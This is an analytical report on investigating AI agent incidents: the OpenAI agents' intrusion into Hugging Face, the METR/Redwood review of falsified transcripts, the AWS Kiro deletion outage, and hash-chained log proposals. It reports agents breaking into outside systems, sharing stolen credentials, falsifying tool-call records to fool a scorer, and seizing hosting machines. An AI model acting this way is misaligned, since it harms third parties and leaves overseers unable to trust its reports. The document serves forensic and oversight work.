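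| The name of OpenAI's package server appeared in Hugging Face's evidence | Outsiders would rarely know the name, but Hugging Face might have had it for an innocent reason, since OpenAI was a customer |
| Both investigations found the same Organization 1 account | The account's login details had leaked, so an unrelated intruder could have used it too |

Some invented numbers show how much one match might add. Suppose the prior odds that the two companies were investigating the same incident were 1 to 1,000. If the incidents were separate, there might still be a 9% chance that both credentials were ones Hugging Face had replaced. If there was only one incident, this would be almost certain. The match would then be about 11 times as likely with one incident as with two, which raises the odds only to roughly 1 to 90. OpenAI is similarly cautious, saying that the credentials made a single incident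 "possible".

Suppose the server's name had a 50% chance of appearing in Hugging Face's evidence if there was one incident, but a 1 in 1,000 chance if there were two. For the shared account, suppose the chances were 80% and 1 in 500. The likelihood ratios are then 500 and 400. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 1,000 by both ratios gives odds of 200 to 1 in favour of a single incident.

The credentials should not add another factor of 11 to that, because they came from the Organization 1 account, and an unrelated intruder who used the same account could also have found them. Their weight also depends on how many Hugging Face credentials OpenAI had found, since two matches out of two would be stronger evidence than two out of fifty.

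The three matches show that the same activity reached both companies, but not who directed it. An outsider who had taken over OpenAI's test machines and attacked Hugging Face from there would have left the same credentials, server name and account. To rule this out, an investigator needs OpenAI's records of the test runs, where the agents' requests for these actions should appear. Those records have faults that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had to work around in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

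In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* added evidence from outside both companies. It described public web links in which agents had stored pieces of code. When the investigators joined the pieces together, they found one program that scanned Hugging Face's internal network and another that referred to OpenAI's package server. Hugging Face confirmed that the recovered code matched what it had found in its own investigation. Two programs stored in the same unusual way need not have the same author, but this match makes an unrelated author much less likely.

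### About 17,600 actions and two models

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (27 July 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered logs from an outside sandbox that the agents had used as a base, translated them into individual commands and matched these with its own platform's logs.

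The two records together are better than either alone. The agents had full control of the outside sandbox and could have altered its logs. Hugging Face's logs show what reached its systems, but not what the agents tried elsewhere. Where the two records agree, a forger would have had to change both. The total counts only the actions Hugging Face could recover, so the true number may be higher.

It is also not a count of attacks on Hugging Face. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number for each day:

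| Date in July | Actions |
|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 |
| 10 | 1,135 |
| 11 | 7,677 |
| 12 | 3,892 |
| 13 | 1,130 |

These add up to 17,613, the exact total in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the events. OpenAI dates the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's production systems to the early hours of 11 July, so at least 4,914 of the actions, or 28%, came before the leak. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune.

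Reading so many entries by hand was impractical, so Hugging Face used AI for the analysis. Safeguards on commercial models blocked the attack commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company therefore ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. A model can misread a command or group unrelated ones, so the clusters are less certain than the individual log entries.

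Hugging Face could not tell from its own logs which model was behind the actions. OpenAI used its records of the tests to attribute them to two models. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Agents running this model carried out the main sequence of steps in the break-in and reached the widest range of systems. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a commercial product running with reduced safeguards. Agents running it checked leaked credentials, ran code on one of Hugging Face's production machines and read small amounts of private data.

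OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 17,600 actions each model performed, so outsiders cannot check its statement that the research model was the main driver. The company also has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since it sells GPT-5.6 and never meant to release the other model. But its report describes several intrusions by GPT-5.6 agents in detail, which makes the report more believable.

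The division is also blurred because agents running on each model exchanged credentials and techniques on an improvised message board. One GPT-5.6 agent took a Hugging Face credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. The agent chose to use the credential, but could do so only because another agent had posted it. As with the two support tickets that an agent needed to read together, a percentage split would not describe this properly.

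On Gruber and Hilgert's scale, the break-in is closest to an action derived from an ambiguous instruction. OpenAI had told its agents to exploit software flaws, but only in the targets it had set up, and they attacked Hugging Face to pursue their assigned goal. The mining on Alibaba's servers did not help with the assigned tasks, so if an agent chose to mine, it initiated the action itself.

Schneier asked why the United States was not charging OpenAI under its main computer crime law, and suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. A commenter replied that intent would be hard to prove and that the case looked more like recklessness. Proving recklessness would depend on what OpenAI's staff knew and when. On 27 June, after a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning of the internal network, staff traced it to an ExploitGym run.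 The on-call team advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

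## Investigating with partly false transcripts in the METR and Redwood report

OpenAI's records of the test runs were the best evidence of which agents had attacked Hugging Face and why, and OpenAI held all of them. In late July 2026, the company gave three outsiders access. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities and risks of advanced AI systems. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, joined them under contract to METR. The transcripts they received lacked timestamps for individual actions, and agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of them.

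### Seven questions and six days

Under an agreement of 29 July, Wijk and colleagues were to establish which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added a seventh question, whether the ExploitGym test had itself encouraged the behaviour. The agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI had handled the incident.

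Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July. The period formally began on 26 June, but the investigators saw almost nothing from before 7 July.

OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises but invited them back twice, for six days in total. On the first visit they worked with about 80 transcripts and then 200 more, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for any ExploitGym run that mentioned the agents' improvised message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts, all with the model's full written reasoning. The investigators also had a copy of the message board. Its 1.2 million entries were mostly fragments of files and formed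 over 70,000 messages and files when assembled.

### Tracing messages to the runs that wrote them

Agents posted under names they had chosen, but nothing stopped one from using another's name, and one agent admitted doing so by accident. The name on a message was therefore weak evidence of who wrote it, and the tool call that posted the message was much better evidence. On 13 July some agents began adding cryptographic signatures. By the end of that day, 19 of them had sent 429 signed messages, though at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it.

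On their second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and searched the set of transcripts for the runs that had produced them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the runs for only three of those. With so small a sample, the share of attack messages whose runs were in the set could have been anywhere from about 4% to 48%, but most of the record was missing even at 48%. OpenAI repeated the search with about 300 messages, estimated the share at roughly 30%, and collected the larger set.

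The investigators then drew another 100 messages. This time they found both the run and the tool call for 93, the run alone for six, and neither for one. In several of the six cases, the transcript ended too early or a reset had wiped part of it. The categories in their table add up to 101, so they may have counted one message twice.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts record a bit over 90% of it. A sample of 100 alone supports slightly weaker claims, because the 95% range starts at about 94.6% for the first figure and runs from 86% to 97% for the second. A separate estimate, that resets had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity, is consistent with the second figure.

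This check starts from messages, so it could not reveal an agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting anything. The investigators found agents passing files to each other in other places, though they think this was a small minority of the communication.

The larger set contained 1,074 runs of OpenAI's unreleased research model and 122 of GPT-5.6 Sol, so GPT-5.6 accounts for about 10% of the agents that mentioned the board. The investigators estimate that GPT-5.6's share of the attack was roughly 5%. Their report gives this as a share of the agents, Greenblatt's summary gives it as a share of the activity, and neither shows the calculation. Outsiders had been unable to check OpenAI's statement that the research model was the main driver, and either version of the estimate supports it.

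OpenAI chose and supplied the transcripts, so it could in principle have left out a third model's transcripts. The message tracing makes this unlikely. If a third model had written a tenth of the messages, about ten of the 100 should have been untraceable, but only one was.

### Reconstructing the missing times

Each transcript came with an approximate start and end time but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these in the time available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, such as in a website's reply, and spaced the entries between those moments evenly. If an agent saw 14:00 at entry 200 and 14:30 at entry 260, entry 230 would get 14:15. But if the command at entry 201 took 25 minutes to run, the true time of entry 230 would be about 14:27.

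They tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. These results overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster, so a hidden one usually had another close by. Where known times were sparse, the worst estimate was off by about nine hours.

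As an outside check, the investigators asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The times they already had were correct to within seconds for the ten actions where the agent had seen the time, and to within a few minutes for the ten where the time was estimated. Ten accurate estimates are reassuring, but they could still occur if as many as a quarter of all estimates were badly wrong.

The times are good enough to show that hundreds of agents joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, but they are less reliable for deciding which of two agents acted first. One seemingly falsified record appeared to be older than the message board, and the investigators concluded that its time was probably wrong or that it was not a falsification.

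### What the false records change

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, agents had found ways to make some of the recorded tool calls or results differ from what happened. An investigator reading these transcripts therefore can't make the usual assumption that the agent ran each command shown and received the reply shown. The agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts to check that they had solved the task in the intended way.

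Every falsification that Wijk and colleagues found was a small experiment and easy to notice. In one, the recorded reply was a test word that the recorded command could not have produced. The reply also came back immediately, although the command included a pause, and the agent expressed excitement in its reasoning that the trick had worked. Investigators can check other transcripts for impossible replies and timing, but a careful forger would avoid both.

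The 7% figure is the share of transcripts with at least one false record, so the share of records that are false is far smaller. If each transcript held 2,000 tool calls and each of the 96 had ten false ones, only about 1 call in 2,700 would be false. So few false calls would hardly affect a count of how many agents joined the attack. They matter much more when a case depends on a single tool call, because an agent with something to hide would falsify that call. The investigator then needs a record from a system the agent did not control, such as Hugging Face's logs.

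OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, which came from OpenAI. The company may have meant that no agent rewrote a log afterwards, and the outside investigators found no successful case of that either. The agents changed what the logging system received, and the system then accurately recorded that false input. A tamper-evident log would not have helped, since it protects an entry only after it has been written.

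The investigators give several reasons for thinking that larger falsifications were unlikely. Agents had to take preparatory steps, which their transcripts still recorded. The tests the investigators saw were crude, far short of a falsification that left no sign. If agents had progressed that far, some half-successful attempts should have turned up. The investigators also saw no messages on the board announcing such a success, though they did not search for these thoroughly.

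The argument from half-successful attempts is reasonable, but it depends on the search finding them reliably. The search missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had founded the board, and the investigators expect that more than 96 transcripts were affected. The agents' written reasoning gives some extra protection against being misled, because a separate search found no sign that the agents had tried to falsify it too.

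Events after 13 July are harder to rule out. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator control of the machines that hosted it, so they could have deleted or changed messages. The investigators had no transcripts from those days.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI first said the agents were trying to get the answers. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company described them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Hugging Face's summary, which Schneier quotes, also lists reference solutions among the things the agents expected to find. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later replaced its wording about answer keys with a weaker statement about apparent connections.

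Wijk and colleagues think most agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. They had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and label every motive it found.

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts at the task | 89 |
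| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the first two motives, so these labels alone barely help distinguish between the two accounts. When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other attempts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check its choices carefully.

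The order of events is better evidence. Within hours of the board's creation on 8 July, agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. An agent that already had the answer had little reason to break into Hugging Face for it two days later, but it did have a reason to find out how the scorer would judge the way it got the answer. OpenAI was not using a scorer that checked this, so someone who knew only how the test really worked could easily have missed the motive.

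Still, the rival account is partly right. The agent that started the search for Hugging Face credentials was interested in a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at similar tasks, which could contain a solution or clues about scoring. The 100 agents also joined after the attack began, so their motives may differ from those of the few that started it.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. This ratio does not measure the effect of impossibility alone, because agents with hard tasks may also have worked longer and had more time to find the board.

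Instructions from other agents make it harder to distinguish an agent that follows orders from one that acts on its own. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from a single coordinating agent, either directly or through other agents. The coordinating agent had no authority over them, so its messages resembled planted text. But the agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, so deception alone doesn't explain their actions.

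### When the model reading the logs had also taken part

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, so three people could not read them in six days. Wijk and colleagues had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The agents searched the whole set for twelve kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided free.

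The analysing agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. When the agents searched for runs in which an agent had considered alerting a human, only three to six of the ten they returned were genuine.

Other tests also give reason for caution. The Who&When benchmark, published in 2025, uses logs of failed tasks from 127 systems of cooperating agents. People marked which agent was responsible for each failure and the step where it made the decisive mistake. The best method originally tested named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. Later that year, a method called Abduct-Act-Predict found the right step in 47.5% of the logs from automatically generated systems and 29.3% of those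 from systems built by people. The ReplayRCA results from 2026 suggest that today's models are considerably stronger, but the Who&When logs were also far shorter than the ones from OpenAI.

GPT-5.6 Sol also had a possible conflict of interest, because agents running it had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it often took the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. The analysing agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysing agent suggested that the first had, if anything, made the behaviour sound too worrying.

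The investigators saw no clear lie in the analysis but could not rule one out. This uncertainty especially affects their finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people, because that finding depends on GPT-5.6 having reported few attempts. GPT-5.6 could have reported few because there were few or because it was biased.

Hugging Face had avoided the conflict by analysing its logs with GLM-5.2, which had no part in the attack. A second model from another developer could have reread a sample of OpenAI's transcripts. The investigators could also have inserted known examples of deception and counted how many GPT-5.6 found. Its failure to find more deception in the real transcripts would be meaningful evidence that little was missed if it had found 45 of 50 inserted examples, but very weak evidence if it had found only 10.

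In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents, and METR reports that they found several new weaknesses. METR now argues that companies should protect the tools they use to observe agents as carefully as they protect critical security systems.

### How independent the investigation was

METR had published its standard for such investigations on 28 July, one day before the agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes what METR asked for, which was much more than the three investigators received.

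| What METR wanted for a full investigation | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most of them only on the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None |
| Weeks or months | Six days on the premises |

The research model's unavailability mattered most for working out what caused the agent's actions. OpenAI had cut off access to the model after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. Nobody could therefore repeat a run without the message board, or without the impossible task, to see whether the agent would still attack Hugging Face.

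Critics objected to calling the investigation independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed to the list of questions and could remove any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of the agreement's terms. METR also depends on OpenAI's goodwill for access to the next incident. Some critics thought the investigators should have withdrawn when the agreement excluded the earlier events in which agents had learned to use message boards.

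The investigators partly answer this in their report. They took no payment apart from the computing credit, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and credit OpenAI with eventually providing a nearly complete set of transcripts. They say only that the causes in training were not covered by the agreement.

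The investigators' openness about these terms makes it easier to judge each finding separately. OpenAI had little reason to want the report to publish the false records or to give an account of the agents' motives that differed from its own, so its influence over the report is a poor reason to doubt either. The small share attributed to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI sells, and the rarity of attempts to deceive people are both convenient for the company. Message tracing gives some independent support for the small share, but the finding that attempts to deceive people were rare still depends largely on GPT-5.6's own reading of the transcripts.

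## Agents using an engineer's permissions, the AWS outage and proposed log standards

OpenAI let outsiders read its agents' transcripts, but the public has only press reports and Amazon's statements about an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025. The reports and statements disagree about whether to blame an AI agent or an engineer. The agent was working with the engineer's permissions, as in the invented case of the deleted orders table.

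### What the Financial Times and Amazon say happened

Four people familiar with the outage told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system that shows customers their cloud spending (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, February 2026). Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees said AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them. The engineers also did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require.

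Amazon replied that user error, not AI, caused the outage. It blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on) and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The outage affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

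Both accounts can be true. The newspaper's sources say Kiro deleted the environment, which Amazon's statement doesn't deny. Amazon says the permissions were too broad, which would explain why nothing prevented the change, and the sources don't dispute that. Calling the incident "user error" mainly assigns responsibility for it.

Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but an engineer may have been less likely to do so. If, to use invented numbers, Kiro deleted the environment in 5% of repairs like this one and engineers did so in 0.1%, the deletion would be 50 times as likely with Kiro, even with equally broad permissions. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no rates.

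A similar accident caused less argument because the person involved explained it himself. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes how Claude Code deleted a live database while Alexey Grigorev was using it to update a website. A setup mistake on a new laptop had led the agent to treat the production system as safe to delete. Grigorev accepted that he had relied too much on the agent and removed checks that should have stopped it.

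Some later descriptions of the AWS outage go beyond the evidence. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, says Kiro made "unauthorized changes", although the Financial Times' sources said engineers had allowed it to make changes. Quinn's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026) says the action was a teardown and replacement by CloudFormation, the AWS service that builds systems from written templates, but names no source.

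The Financial Times also reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute is about which part of the company it affected.

### The records that could help settle the dispute

Amazon has an internal postmortem on the outage, according to the Financial Times. That document and the records behind it could answer several questions that the public statements leave open.

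| Record | What it could help decide |
|---|---|
| Kiro's transcript | Whether the engineer asked for the deletion or set a broader task |
| Kiro's approval settings and any approvals | Whether Kiro asked first, and what the engineer saw before agreeing |
| The role's permissions and their history | Who made the role too broad, and when |
| Rules and approvals for production changes | Why nobody else had to approve this change |
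| The postmortem and its earlier drafts | What Amazon's own investigators concluded, and whether they changed their minds |

The approval records matter most. If Kiro normally asks before acting, either somebody approved the deletion, somebody had told Kiro not to ask, or the check failed. Amazon's explanation, a broad role, doesn't establish which of these happened. An engineer who read and approved a request to delete the environment made a much clearer error than one who had switched off routine prompts weeks earlier.

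Earlier drafts could matter because Amazon has changed such a document before. In March 2026, Amazon staff met to discuss outages on its shopping site. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting. Only the first version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents.

Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The deleted phrase is weak evidence that AI caused more of the outages, because Amazon could have removed it to avoid embarrassment or because it was wrong. A comment in the document's history explaining the deletion would be better evidence.

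### Degrees of responsibility

Some researchers have tried to put a number on how far each factor contributed to an outcome. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, a proposed design for investigating groups of agents, describe a measure that Chockler and Halpern published in 2004:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other factors that would have to change before this one became decisive. A factor is decisive if changing it alone would have prevented the outcome, in which case k is 0 and its degree of responsibility is 1. If one other factor must change first, k is 1 and the degree is 1/2.

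Suppose an agent deletes a production environment. The engineer's role allows it, and the company has switched off the rule that a second person must approve such changes. The scores depend on what would otherwise have happened:

| What would have happened otherwise | Agent's deletion | Engineer's broad role | Missing approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer would have refused | 1 | 1 | 1 |
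| A reviewer would have approved | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| A reviewer would have refused, but without the agent the engineer would have deleted the environment by hand | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

In the top row, changing any one factor would have saved the environment, so all three score 1. As with the two support tickets, the scores are not shares of blame, so the engineer's error does not lower the agent's score. In the middle row, restoring the approval rule would not have been enough, because the reviewer's decision would also have had to change.

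The bottom row is closest to Amazon's argument about manual action. The agent's score falls to 1/2 because stopping the agent would have made a difference only if the engineer's plan had also changed. But using this row requires evidence that the engineer would have deleted the environment, such as a written plan to rebuild it, and not just evidence that the engineer had permission to delete it.

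The measure has serious limits as a guide to blame. It gives the same score to a careless act and a reasonable one if both were decisive, and investigators can use it only if they already know how the factors interact. Sardianos and colleagues cite a study with human participants in which no formal measure consistently matched people's judgments of responsibility.

They also don't use 1/(1+k) in their own design. Their definition of a cause lets an investigator hold other factors at their actual values but not change them, so there is no k to count. They propose a different measure for cases where several agents could each have done the same harm, which makes it possible to spread an act so widely that stopping any one agent would have changed nothing. They call this "attribution laundering". Their measure compares stopping all the agents with stopping them one at a time:

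synergy residual = (effect of stopping all − sum of the effects of stopping each alone) ÷ effect of stopping all

If either of two agents would have deleted the table without the other, stopping one has an effect of 0 and stopping both has an effect of 1. The residual is (1 − 0 − 0) ÷ 1 = 1, which points to the combination of agents. If the deletion needed both agents, the residual is (1 − 1 − 1) ÷ 1 = −1. Sardianos and colleagues have not tested the measure on real cases. They caution that a related warning signal, designed for use while agents are running, could flag ordinary backup agents as an attempt to hide responsibility.

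### Credentials that name the person and the agent

The AWS dispute would be easier to investigate if an agent never acted under an engineer's name. With the delegated credential South proposes, the log would record both the agent and the engineer, and the agent would have to prove what the engineer had allowed it to do.

AWS already records something like this for one of its own agent services. When the agent calls another AWS service, the log gives the agent's role as the actor and can carry the person's identifier in a separate field, called sourceIdentity. For the deleted orders table, the change might look like this:

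| Field | Shared credential | Delegated credential |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 02:14:07 UTC | 02:14:07 UTC |
| Action | Delete table "orders" | Delete table "orders" |
| Actor | Engineer | Coding agent, session 88 |
| On behalf of | No such field | Engineer |
| Permitted task | No such field | Repair the failed update |

The entry doesn't help establish whether the engineer or the agent issued the command if they shared a credential. With the delegated credential, a command she typed in the ordinary way would appear under her own name, so the entry is strong evidence that the command came through the agent, provided that only the agent's software could use its credential. An engineer who could copy it could make her own command look like the agent's.

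The reverse can happen if the agent finds the engineer's ordinary token on her laptop and uses that instead. A company that introduces delegated credentials therefore has to keep ordinary tokens out of the agent's reach. Even a genuine entry shows only whom the agent was working for, not that she asked for the deletion. The permitted task is better evidence of what she asked for. If she authorised only a repair, it is harder to argue that the agent was following instructions when it deleted a table.

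Separate identities also allow separate permissions. AWS adds labels to calls made through its tool servers for agents, and customers can write access rules that check for those labels. A rule could let an engineer delete a production environment but stop her agent from doing so. The labels indicate only that a call came through one of these servers, although AWS says they distinguish AI-driven actions from human-initiated ones. If an engineer types "delete the environment" to an agent, the resulting call gets the labels even though a person initiated it.

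### How a hash chain protects a log

A log that records the right actor is of little use if somebody can edit the name later. Most proposals for agent logs address this with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a sound method such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash.

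Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes many internet standards, uses hashes to link each log entry to the one before:

1. The recorder takes the whole previous entry.
2. It writes the entry in a standard form, so that differences in layout or the order of fields cannot affect the hash.
3. It calculates the SHA-256 hash of the result.
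4. It stores that hash in the new entry.

The session's opening entry has no earlier hash to store. A checker later recalculates every hash and compares it with the one in the next entry. With invented hashes shortened to four characters, a log might look like this:

| Entry | Content | Stored hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent session starts | None | 7c1e |
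| 2 | Agent requests deletion of "orders" | 7c1e | b90a |
| 3 | Database reports success | b90a | 42d7 |

If somebody changes "Agent" to "Engineer" in entry 2, its hash changes from b90a to, say, 15f3, which no longer matches the hash stored in entry 3. Removing entry 2 also breaks the chain, because the hash stored in entry 3 doesn't match the entry that now comes before it.

The chain cannot reveal an action that the recorder never received. If the agent deleted the table through an unmonitored command line, the recorder would link the entries before and after the deletion, and every hash would match. The chain also cannot show that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. A hash chain would have preserved Horizon's misattributed transactions and the false tool-call records in OpenAI's transcripts.

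Somebody who controls the whole log can change an entry and then recalculate every later hash. To detect this, a checker needs an earlier hash that the forger could not alter. A digital signature can also help, but only if the forger does not have the signing key. In Sharif's draft, signatures are optional and use the agent's own key, so an intruder who took over the agent might be able to sign false entries.

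### Testing the Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) adds two layers to a hash chain. The system groups entries into batches, of 100 in most tests. It hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes pairs of hashes until one is left for the batch, a structure called a Merkle tree. A company can prove that an entry belongs to a batch of 100 by supplying about seven other hashes instead of the other 99 entries. The system also publishes a hash covering that batch and the batches before it on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single company controls.

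The researchers edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 invented events. The hash chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed only the changes to the final entry, because there was no later entry to reveal them. The batches caught those changes too. When the researchers wrote an alternative history with its own valid hashes, neither the chain nor the batches revealed it, but comparison with the published hashes did every time. None of the checks produced false alarms.

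These results mostly confirm that the program follows the mathematics, so ten positions are enough to show which changes each layer can catch. They are less informative about a real intruder, who might act before the next hash is sent. At one event a second, a batch of 100 takes 100 seconds to fill, whereas the PocketOS deletion took only nine. Until the batch fills, somebody who controls the machine can rewrite it.

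Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Recording also added little delay in a short test on 38 events from real coding runs. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network. Delay, storage and cost are therefore poor reasons to leave agent logs unprotected, although a company that doesn't need to prove its logs to outsiders can use cheaper storage that does not allow changes.

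The system's list of fields may be as useful as its hashes. For each action, it records what the model proposed, which policy checks ran, who approved the action, what command ran and what changed. It also records the material the agent drew on, the versions of its software and any agent that delegated the work. In the AWS dispute, the approval field could show whether anyone had agreed to the deletion, and the environment field could show whether the agent was targeting production or a test system.

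Separate fields make such entries easier to find. In a simulated attack, searching the plain log by keyword for safety checks returned 79 entries, only one of which was relevant. Searching the right field returned only that entry. The researchers chose both the attack and the searches, so an investigator facing an unfamiliar incident should expect a smaller advantage.

### Comparing the four proposals

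Agent Audit Trail and Agent Flight Recorder specify what to write in a log. HANSARD covers the whole process from recording to attribution. Auditable Agents, by Nian and colleagues, sets out what a log must contain before an auditor can reach a verdict.

| Proposal | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit Trail | Whether linked entries have changed, and which agent they name | Who instructed the agent, and any action outside the log | None, as it is a draft specification |
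| Auditable Agents | Whether the log has the fields needed to check a rule | Whether the recorded fields were true | Separate tests of blocking, logging and recovery tools |
| Agent Flight Recorder | That published history has not changed, even if outsiders distrust the company | Actions the recorder missed, and the truth of entries made after a takeover | Mostly simulated runs |
| HANSARD | Gaps in monitored channels, and the strongest claim the evidence allows | Actions through unmonitored channels | None, as it is a proposed design |

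Sharif's draft has two weaknesses for an investigation like the one into the deleted table. It requires every entry to identify the agent, but not the person the agent is working for. To protect privacy, it also records a hash of a tool call's details instead of the details. An investigator who finds the full deletion command on the engineer's laptop could check it against the hash, but the log alone would show only that a database tool ran at 02:14. The draft is one person's proposal, and the IETF had not endorsed the March 2026 version.

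Nian and colleagues assess a log on five questions: what the agent did, in what context, whether the agent followed the rules, who was responsible and whether the record is trustworthy. A log can fail on just one of these, so signing it does not make up for a missing approval field.

The case for better logs rests partly on a scan that found 617 security problems in six open-source agent projects. This evidence is indirect, since insecure software can still keep good logs. A tool that checks actions before they run and signs a record of each is more relevant. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped about 6 of 500 harmless calls.

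The researchers also describe a way to recover some information when the logs are gone. Each agent's model leaves a hidden statistical pattern in its word choices, which an auditor with the right key can look for. In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. After the researchers removed every agent's identifier, agent-level attribution fell to between 22% and 24%. If that is a simple share of correct answers, random guessing would do about as well. The method identifies which agent wrote a passage, not who ran a command, and it has to be installed before the incident.

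HANSARD does the most to detect missing entries. It places recorders outside the agents' control at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory changes and delegation to another agent. Each channel numbers its entries, so if a log goes from 42 to 44, entry 43 is missing. The numbering exposes deleted or withheld entries, but an action taken through a channel with no recorder gets no number and leaves no gap.

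The design also limits what an investigator may conclude:

- At E0, the investigator has only an account pieced together from the log and can suggest explanations.
- At E1, protected and complete records from one recorder allow a description of what they contain.
- At E2, replays that test the suspected cause allow a claim about causation.
- At E3, independent records from separate organisations allow the investigator to name the responsible party.

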